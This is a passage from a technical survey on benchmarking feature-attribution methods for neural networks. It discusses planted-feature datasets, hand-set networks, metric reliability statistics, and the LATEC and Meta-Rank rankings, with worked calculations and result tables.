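*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that builds each time series as $x = n + f$, where $n$ is a background signal and $f$ is a pattern that is zero outside a known window. In the example dataset, each series has 100 time steps of random noise. One class contains a single bump and the other a short oscillation, each lasting 30 steps at a random position. The software records the window and computes, among other metrics, the share of the attribution that falls inside it, which would be 30% for an attribution spread evenly over the series.

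Baer warns that a network may find accidental differences between the classes, and the example dataset might contain one. Its values are standardized, and if this is done separately for each series, the bump also affects the steps outside its window. A bump that averages 1.5 over 30 of 100 steps raises the series mean by 0.45, so subtracting the mean lowers the other 70 steps by 0.45. The oscillation has a mean near zero, so it causes almost no shift. A network could then recognize the class from the steps outside the window, and a correct map would score lower for highlighting them.

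### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues close much of this gap by making the original features useless. For each picture, they keep the label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the resulting label. A network that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test pictures, its chance of reaching 65% accuracy is less than 1 in 10,000.

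They measure the share of the attribution that falls in the region $F$ where the planted feature can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |R_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |R_i|}$$

The region is relevant even in pictures without the watermark, because a network may use the watermark's absence as evidence. It doesn't matter which part of the watermark the network uses, since every part lies inside the region.

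They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with $r = 0.5$. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have placed 40% there. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

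Accuracy constrains a network's decisions more tightly than it constrains the network's scores. Suppose a network's score is ten times the watermark signal plus a small amount that depends on the bird. The bird never changes the decision, so accuracy is perfect, but a correct map would still give the bird some credit. This could explain why a map gives the watermark 90% of the credit, but probably not why it gives only 69%.

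When $r$ is above 0.5, both the bird and the planted feature are informative, and Shapley values give a lower limit for the planted feature's share of the credit. Suppose the planted feature is a watermark and $r = 0.8$. A perfect network then has 50% accuracy with neither feature, 100% with the watermark, and at most 80% with the bird alone. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, so on average it adds at least 35 of the 50 points. It should therefore get at least 70% of the credit, and in general at least $1.5 - r$. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but no method showed this trend for the other planted features.

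They also gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The networks classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so they must have used the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This result gives little support for reading attention weights as attributions. The test may be a little harsh, because these networks pass information between neighbouring words before the attention step, so attention to the next word could still draw on the article.

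Another approach is to check after training that the network uses the planted feature. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers plant particular words in texts, verify that the trained model relies on them, and only then check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

A high score also needs a control, since a method might highlight a watermark only because it stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained with a watermark that indicates the class, a watermark that doesn't, or no watermark. It concludes that salience, not usefulness for the task, drives the explanations.

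### More complex reasoning

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested whether attribution methods work when a network combines several features. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black pictures that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers choose a rule that labels each of the 12 possible combinations, then test the network on new pictures of every combination. Some combinations differ in only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all 12 shows which objects the network's decisions depend on.

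There are seven rules, two simple and five complex. In one simple rule, the answer depends only on the large box, and in the other, only on the letter. One complex rule requires both boxes. Another is conditional. If the large box is present, the answer is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the large box is absent, the answer depends on the letter.

A method succeeds on a combination if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every combination under both simple rules. Under the complex rules, only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods,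 highlighted almost every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out from them which rule the network followed.

Part of this failure comes from how Kim and colleagues define which objects are relevant. Under the conditional rule, when a picture has both boxes and the letter B, they count the boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, because the large box is present. But if the large box were missing, the letter would determine the answer. If the network outputs 0 for pictures that the rule doesn't cover, the exact Shapley values are ½ for the letter, ½ for the small box and 0 for the large box. The boxes get only half the credit, so a perfectly computed Shapley explanation would fail the test. The results under the simple rules are easier to trust, because the irrelevant objects never affect the answer under those rules.

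### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, combines planted features with removal. Its dataset has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit. Removing a wing therefore produces a kind of picture the network was trained on, which avoids a major problem with ordinary deletion tests.

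They score three Co-12 properties from 0 to 1, after adding up the attribution within each part:

- For correctness, they apply the single-deletion check to whole parts, using rank correlation. Unrelated rankings score 0.5.
- For contrastivity, they explain two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. If one shares its beak and tail and the other its wings and feet, each map should favour the matching pair.
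- For completeness, they check whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species, then apply the preservation and deletion checks to them. A penalty for highlighting unimportant parts stops a method from simply highlighting everything.

The network's reasoning is still only partly known. Several sets of parts may be enough to identify a species. The first completeness check compares the map with whichever set matches it best, so a map could get a perfect score for showing the beak and tail when the network used the wings and feet. The correctness check treats parts separately, so it has trouble with parts that can replace each other, like the two inputs of an OR function. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they compare maps with a simplified picture of the network.

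The evaluation covered 24 combinations of predictor and explanation method. The table gives the average score across the three properties for six methods on three networks. RISE hides random parts of a picture and records how the output changes.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
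| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the network. Grad-CAM comes first on VGG-16 but fourth on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. LIME scored low, apparently because the researchers recorded only whether a patch was important and ignored its weight. LIME's completeness was similar to that of Integrated Gradients. BagNet had the highest score, 0.90. It processes small patches separately, which suits a map that scores regions one by one. Every method was weak on correctness.

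### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues do not train their networks, which avoids uncertainty about what the networks have learned. Their main network identifies the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and about half the pixels in each patch stay grey.

The network first has to recognize a colour, which it does with ordinary ReLU units. For whole numbers, the function

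$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such functions gives a detector for a single number, $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ is

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr).$$

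For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel with exactly these values gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with the values (255, 127, 5) gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Convolutional layers then count the detected pixels of each colour, and a softmax function turns the counts into probabilities. Extra units respond to any colour outside the design and disturb the count, to imitate how unpredictably trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

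In the answer key, pixels of the winning colour score 1, pixels of the other colours −1 and background pixels 0. The researchers compare a map with the key $g$ by computing

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|},$$

where $a_j$ is the score of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. If the map is (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the key is (1, 1, 0), precision and recall are both 0.75, and so is F1. A method needs at least 0.5 to pass.

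| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for networks | Passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how it divides the picture into patches |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes with the grey background as its baseline, fails with black |
| Occlusion, which covers one small area at a time | Passes with grey as the covering colour, fails with black |
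| Grad-CAM | Passes on positive pixels, against a smoothed key |

The grey (20, 20, 20) looks almost the same as black, so a user could easily pick the wrong baseline. But black fails partly because the designers made the network react unpredictably to it. The result is a good warning about baselines, though it doesn't show how often trained networks react this way.

Even knowing exactly how the network works does not settle what the scores should be. The key gives every pixel of a losing colour the same −1, but because of the softmax function, some of these pixels affect the winner's probability more than others. If three colours have 12, 10 and 8 pixels, one more pixel of the second colour lowers the winner's probability about six times as much as one more pixel of the third. A method that reported this difference would be right about the probability but score worse against the key.

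Researchers can also use known answers to test other metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods on this network by F1, insertion and deletion. They report a rank correlation with F1 of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, but the correlations calculated from their printed rankings are −0.36 and −0.19. Either way, insertion and deletion predicted the F1 ranking poorly.

### The argument for filtering

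Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which fails in such a simple setting is unreliable in more complex ones, so developers can filter it out early. They define a method $\mathcal{A}$ as faithful for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if its faithfulness $M$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$ on every model in the class:

$$\forall f \in \mathcal{F}: \quad M(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma$$

Here $D$ is the data. As in any sanity check, only a failure is conclusive. This reasoning is sound if the hand-set network is of a kind the method is meant to work on. Its layers are of the usual kinds, and one of the designed networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. But most users care about one trained network, and a method that is not faithful for every network might still work on theirs.

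### A worked unit test

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) breaks the evaluation of attribution methods into small tests, as programmers do when they check one function at a time. Most of its tabular tests pair artificial data with a network whose weights are set by hand to produce a single kind of behaviour, such as a logical AND or one feature cancelling another.

In the cancellation test, a feature $c$ cancels the effect of a feature $x$, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. A minimal network with this behaviour is $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 10c)$. The answer key for the input $(x, c) = (3, 1)$ starts with both features at zero, then adds $x$ first and $c$ second. Adding $x$ raises the output from 0 to 6, and adding $c$ lowers it back to 0, so the correct scores are (6, −6).

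Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0), which doesn't show the conflict at all, because the ReLU unit stays inactive along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are (3, −3), because they average over both feature orders, and in one of them neither feature changes the output. The mean squared errors are 36 for Integrated Gradients and 9 for the Shapley values. Lee and colleagues report roughly the same pattern over the full test, with errors of 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.055 for sampled Shapley values.

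The Shapley values lose points only because they average over both orders of adding the features, while the key uses one. In another test, where a categorical feature sets the weight of a continuous one, the key uses the opposite order and adds the categorical feature first. Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score on that test, but the Shapley values don't. Interpreting a failed unit test therefore requires checking its key.

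Attribution errors can also come from the software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 in a test with irrelevant features, where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to the way the Captum toolkit normalizes the scores. With the normalization that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend, the error was zero.

### From toy models to large ones

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on trained networks with three hidden layers, which lets readers check directly whether results on hand-set networks carry over. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model.

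| Method | Cancellation, hand-set | Cancellation, trained | Changing weight, hand-set | Changing weight, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

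Integrated Gradients did much worse than the Shapley values on the hand-set cancellation network but about equally well on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient seldom vanishes entirely. A developer who rejected Integrated Gradients because of its score on the hand-set cancellation network would have lost one of the best methods for the trained networks. Its perfect score on the changing-weight test did not carry over to the trained networks either. KernelSHAP was the worst of these five methods in all four columns, probably because a linear model fits such behaviour badly however the network implements it.

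The trained networks also made prediction errors. On the cancellation data, their mean squared prediction error was 0.160, larger than most of the attribution errors, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods.

Results on language models were more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and one version did this more reliably than the other. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but the score for the best method, which removes words one at a time, fell from 1.00 on the more reliable version to 0.08 on the other.

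Evidence from larger image models mostly suggests that success on toy models does not carry over. When Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far short of the pass mark, even under the simple rules. For Hesse and colleagues' birds, however, real backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed the results, apparently because the networks learned to ignore them. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used removal tests to compare eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets. The rankings often differed between settings, although they changed little during the training of a single network. Since rankings often differ even between full-sized networks, there is little reason to expect a toy model's ranking to hold for them.

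Another approach is to keep a full-sized network and control the input instead. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues start with a picture of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet. They optimize one patch of the picture to raise the score of class $a$, then a second patch to raise the score of class $b$ while leaving the score of $a$ unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. A correct map for class $a$ should give the second patch no credit. This tests the attribution method on learned weights, but Zhang and colleagues object that such pictures are very unlike the training data and that it is unclear which parts of a patch have an effect.

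A failure on a toy model is a good reason to discard a method only if its cause would also be present in the model being explained. A gradient that vanishes in one hand-set unit may not vanish in a trained network, but a map that can't show negative evidence will have that limitation everywhere. A success mainly shows that the method and its software can work. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that is closer to the real case. Before explaining the actual model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned attribution method finds it.

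## Ranking and screening combinations of predictor and attribution method

The same attribution method can do well on one predictor and badly on another. In Hesse and colleagues' tests with cartoon birds, Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG-16 and fourth on a vision transformer. Test results therefore describe a combination of one predictor and one attribution method. Three predictors and five methods make 15 combinations.

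It is fairly safe to compare combinations that share a predictor, but harder to compare across predictors, because some scores depend on the predictor even when the maps are equally good. For example, a deletion curve starts at the predictor's confidence in the intact image. If confidence falls linearly to zero, the area under the curve is 0.45 for a predictor that starts at 0.9 and 0.30 for one that starts at 0.6. Dividing each curve by its starting value makes the areas equal.

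### Three procedures

A tester can discard every combination that fails a required check. This suits sanity checks, where only a failure is conclusive, and Zhang and colleagues propose using their hand-set networks this way. However, this method does not rank the combinations that remain.

Another procedure is to rank the combinations on each metric and average the ranks. Two large benchmarks, LATEC and Meta-Rank, use versions of it. However, averaging can let a good result make up for a bad one. A combination that ranks 1st, 1st and 10th on three metrics has the same average as one that ranks 4th on all three. If the first combination ranked 10th because its map stays the same when the weights are randomized, the average hides a fault that should have ruled it out.

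Screening first and ranking only the combinations that pass avoids this. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues do this in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, although they screen for the predictor's accuracy and not for a property of the maps. LATEC and Meta-Rank do not screen, and neither has a randomization test among its metrics, so a method whose maps don't depend on the weights could still rank high in them.

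### Can the metrics support a ranking?

A ranking is of little use if the metrics behind it give a different order each time. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses tools from psychological testing to examine how consistent these metrics are. Psychologists distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it should) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Checking a faithfulness metric's validity directly requires knowing the correct maps, but a metric has to be reliable to be valid.

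The team trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained all 10,000 test pictures with four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, input times gradient, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They added an edge detector as a control. Two of their metrics were deletion tests that removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant. The third metric, faithfulness, changed one pixel at a time and correlated the change in output with the pixel's score. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

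Their main statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is how much the pictures disagree about the ranking of the methods and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With thousands of pictures and no ties, it is practically the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two pictures.

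| Metric (without the edge detector) | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for deleting the most relevant pixels first with the edge detector included, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The edge detector's rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods did, so including an easy control can make a metric look better at separating the real methods than it is.

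A low alpha is a bigger problem for one picture than for a whole dataset. If the rankings from two pictures correlate at $\alpha$ on average, the average rankings from two separate sets of $N$ pictures should correlate at about

$$\frac{N\alpha}{1+(N-1)\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.13$ and $N = 100$ this is 0.94. A metric can therefore rank methods repeatably over a hundred medical scans even if it is too noisy to pick the best method for a single scan.

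Averaging does not help when two metrics disagree systematically. In this study, the two deletion orders produced opposite rankings. Input times gradient and DeepSHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant were deleted first. The edge detector did well in this test of faithfulness even though it has no access to the network. Like deep Taylor decomposition, it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing such areas with the average colour removes little information.

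Input times gradient and DeepSHAP were at a further disadvantage because they rank the pixels with the most negative scores, which mark evidence against the class, as least relevant. Removing these pixels should raise the network's confidence, but that confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the pictures. On the 1,600 pictures where it was 80% or less, the two methods did better than random removal.

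Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as proof only that metrics can be unreliable. They advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. Others have since taken up the approach. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of the reliability tests to new metrics, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the predictor is trained to raise alpha.

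The conflicts also appear on larger photographs. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) scored eight methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures. Integrated Gradients came first in deletion but seventh in both insertion and ROAD, a deletion test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Their published scores give a rank correlation of −0.62 between deletion and insertion. ROAD has a correlation of −0.33 with ordinary deletion and 0.90 with insertion. The way of filling the gaps apparently mattered more than whether the test removed or added pixels.

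Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, offer a general procedure for testing metrics, with software called MetaQuantus. In their opening example, the plain gradient ranks first of three methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another, and without correct maps nobody can tell which metric is right. They therefore change only the input and the model's weights, because they can measure how those changes affect the prediction. A metric's results should stay about the same after a slight change (noise resilience) and change clearly after a severe one (adversary reactivity), the same two criteria used to compare the original and revised weight randomization tests.

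These criteria are useful for rejecting a metric or choosing its settings, but they are easy to meet. A metric that returned the model's confidence regardless of the map would probably meet both, but it would give every attribution method the same score, so it couldn't rank them.

### Explaining uncertainty instead of the prediction

Schiller and colleagues evaluated combinations of a predictor, a way of measuring its uncertainty, and an attribution method. The attribution maps show which features make the predictor uncertain, and these may differ from the features that produce its prediction.

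They measured uncertainty in two ways. Monte Carlo dropout runs the predictor many times on the same input, switching off random units each time, and takes the variance of the outputs. Monte Carlo dropconnect does the same with random weights instead of units. To explain the uncertainty, they compute an attribution map $e^{(k)}$ for each run $k$ and take the variance of each feature's score over the runs:

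$$u_i = \mathrm{Var}_k\bigl(e_i^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Suppose three runs give two features the scores (2, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 5), which add up to predictions of 3, 5 and 7. The first feature contributes 2 to every prediction, but its variance is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from the second feature.

The study covers four of the twelve Co-12 properties and adds one of its own, called conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty reaches the attributions. There are eight metrics:

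- Correctness: feature flipping replaces features in order of their scores and records the change in uncertainty.
- Consistency: repeatability across random seeds, once by cosine similarity and once by Spearman correlation.
- Continuity: relative input stability (RIS).
- Compactness: the entropy of the scores.
- Conveyance: relative rank improvement (RRI), and uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) in a cosine and a Spearman version.

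For RRI on tabular data, the tester sets one feature to four standard deviations above its mean, which should make the predictor less certain about that feature. If the feature's rank goes from $r$ to $r'$, where 1 is the top, the score is $(r-r')/r$. Falls count more than rises, since a rise from 4th to 1st gives 0.75 but a fall from 1st to 4th gives −3. The average score over 11 features is 0.73 if the altered feature always moves to first place, about −0.65 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −2.02 if it always drops to last.

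UCS compares the map with an approximation worked out from the network's internal activations. For dropout with probability $p$, the approximation is

$$u_i^{\text{lin}} = p(1-p)\sum_j a_j^2\left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2 ,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$. The formula treats the effect of switching off a unit as linear, which can be inaccurate for large activations. A low UCS may therefore be the fault of the approximation.

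The team used two datasets, Wine Quality, with 11 features per wine, and the MNIST digits. They crossed both uncertainty methods with five attribution methods on the wines and four on the digits, 18 combinations in all, and tested each on 500 inputs. These are the wine results for dropconnect:

| Metric | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Input times gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
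| Repeatability, cosine (higher) | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Repeatability, Spearman (higher) | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| RIS (lower) | 45.9 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 4.9 | 172.8 |
| Entropy (lower) | 1.689 | 1.624 | 1.567 | 2.375 | 2.357 |
| RRI (higher) | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.702 | −0.501 | −2.011 |
| UCS, cosine (higher) | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.729 |
| UCS, Spearman (higher) | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.119 |

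LRP and the two gradient-based methods beat SHAP and LIME on nearly everything. Their RRI is close to the maximum of 0.73, while SHAP's is near the value for unrelated rankings. LIME's RRI is almost exactly what it would be if the altered feature always dropped to last place. Random noise would not produce that value, so the cause is probably in how LIME or its software handles extreme values.

The poor results for SHAP and LIME were expected. Taking the variance of the maps is valid only for attribution methods that meet certain conditions, and methods based on random sampling do not meet them. Schiller and colleagues included the two to test whether the metrics would detect the problem. Most did, but RIS ranked SHAP first.

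On the digits, repeatability was nearly perfect for every combination and RIS was close to zero, so neither metric separated the methods. The uncertainty method sometimes mattered more than the attribution method. For input times gradient, the cosine UCS was 0.083 with dropout and 0.993 with dropconnect. This comparison is confounded because dropconnect affected only the last layer and dropout affected all the linear layers.

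### A worked example of screening

In the wine table, the winner depends on the procedure. SHAP has by far the best RIS score, 4.9, so a developer who wants stable maps and looks only at RIS would pick it. But its Spearman repeatability is 0.014, so running it again ranks the features in a practically unrelated order.

Suppose the developer first requires a Spearman repeatability of at least 0.9, an illustrative threshold that does not come from the study. This requirement removes SHAP and LIME. Any threshold from 0.12 to 0.96 would remove the same two methods. Of the three remaining methods, Integrated Gradients has the best RIS, 35.3.

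The result depends heavily on the similarity measure. If the developer required a cosine repeatability of at least 0.9, all five methods would pass and SHAP would rank first again, because its nearly flat maps have a high cosine similarity.

Averaging the ranks over all eight metrics also puts Integrated Gradients first:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.6 |
| Input times gradient | 1.9 |
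| LRP | 2.9 |
| SHAP | 4.1 |
| LIME | 4.5 |

SHAP ranks first on RIS, but this has little effect on its average rank because the average includes seven other metrics. With only RIS and Spearman repeatability, SHAP would have an average rank of 3.0 and beat LRP, at 3.5, even though SHAP's feature rankings are almost random. Screening does not depend in this way on how many other metrics the tester includes.

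The RIS ranking of the three methods that passed the screen is uncertain. Scores vary so much between inputs that their standard deviation is on average about nine times the mean. With 500 inputs, the standard error is therefore roughly 40% of the mean, which is more than the gap between 35.3 and 45.9. A careful developer would treat the three as tied on stability and choose between them on other grounds. The rejection of SHAP also applies only to this version of it. With many more samples per map, SHAP's rankings might become repeatable enough to pass.

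### How reliable the eight metrics were

Schiller and colleagues then checked the metrics themselves, partly with the tests from Tomsett and colleagues. Ranking consistency measures how similar the ranking of attribution methods is across inputs. Inter-method reliability measures whether inputs that score high with one method also score high with the others. Both are average Spearman correlations.

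| Metric | Ranking consistency, wine | Ranking consistency, digits | Inter-method reliability, wine | Inter-method reliability, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Repeatability, Spearman | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| RIS | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RRI | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
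| UCS, cosine | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| UCS, Spearman | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Most metrics ranked the methods fairly consistently on the wine data. This consistency may be partly due to SHAP and LIME, which are easy to rank last, as the edge detector was for CIFAR-10. On the digit data, where neither was included, consistency was lower for every metric except UCS and RIS.

Inter-method reliability was mostly below 0.5, which Schiller and colleagues take as a sign that no single metric is enough. The conclusion is sensible, but low inter-method reliability is not the best evidence for it. It means that the inputs LRP explains badly are not the ones LIME explains badly, which could be true even if the metric were perfect. The conflict between RIS and repeatability over SHAP is stronger evidence. So is the lack of any relation between RRI and UCS, the two measures of conveyance,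 whose correlations on the wines all lay between −0.11 and 0.09. The team interprets RRI and UCS as measuring different sides of conveyance, but one of them may not measure conveyance at all.

### LATEC: many metrics and the spread between them

Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built the LATEC benchmark to reduce the influence of any one metric. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent a shape by points on its surface. It uses three datasets and three network architectures for each type of data. The advertised total of 7,560 combinations comes from counting every metric separately, and there are 378 combinations of predictor and method.

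Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (which Co-12 calls continuity) and three measure complexity. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take the median score over the inputs for each dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the methods. They then combine metrics by averaging each method's ranks within each of the three groups. They also report the standard deviation of those ranks to show how much the metrics disagree. The table gives some of the results for photographs.

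| Method | Faithfulness, mean rank (standard deviation) | Robustness, mean rank (standard deviation) | Complexity, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.0) | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 (3.4) | 4.2 (3.3) | 17.0 |
| Input times gradient | 7.1 (3.9) | 9.8 (4.3) | 4.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 (3.8) | 8.3 (5.2) | 3.0 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 (6.0) | 8.2 (4.4) | 12.3 |
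| LRP | 12.5 (4.0) | 11.2 (4.1) | 1.0 |

The standard deviations of the ranks are large, averaging about 3.4 for faithfulness, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 17 places. Klein and colleagues found that, for photographs, the ranks varied significantly less than random ones in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness.

A method's mean rank for faithfulness can hide large differences between metrics. LRP attention, a method for transformers, has the same mean rank as Integrated Gradients, but it came first on three of the metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Testing it with only one or two metrics could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on which were used.

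The three complexity metrics agreed in every case, but this doesn't show that they are right, because all three treat every pixel separately. They therefore favour maps with a few scattered pixels over maps with one compact patch, even though most people would find the compact patch easier to read. Klein and colleagues warn against relying on these results.

They recommend Expected Gradients (also known as GradientShap) as a first choice because it does well on both faithfulness and robustness. This recommendation depends on treating complexity separately. When all 20 ranks for photographs are averaged, DeepLIFT SHAP leads with a mean rank of 6.0 and Expected Gradients follows with about 7. The robustness result also depends partly on three of the six metrics being closely related measures of relative stability. Expected Gradients came first on all three but only 6th to 9th on the others.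 Counting the three as one metric worsens its mean rank from 4.2 to 5.8, which is still the best but by a smaller margin.

LATEC compares methods only with each other, so the top-ranked of its 17 methods could still be poor. Klein and colleagues say that they did not examine how faithful any method is in absolute terms.

### Meta-Rank: counting wins

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* deals with conflicting results by counting how often each method beats each other method. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, has 26 test cases, each made up of a dataset, a network and an order of pixel removal. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, their scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

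$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations, and one set of scores will seldom satisfy them all exactly. A least-squares solution scores each method by adding up its log odds against the others and dividing by the number of methods. For example, suppose there are three methods, A beats B in 20 of the 26 cases and C in 20 of the 26, and B and C beat each other equally often. The log odds for 20 wins and 6 losses are 1.20, so A scores (1.20 + 1.20)/3 = 0.80 and the other two score −0.40 each. If one method beat another in every case, the log odds would be infinite, so the calculation would need a cap or a small correction.

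| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The single score hides a lot of disagreement between cases. In the benchmark, two rankings count as strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation is above 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and none of 9 when only the order of removal changed. Using ROAD to fill the gaps produced no strong correlations in the four cases tested.

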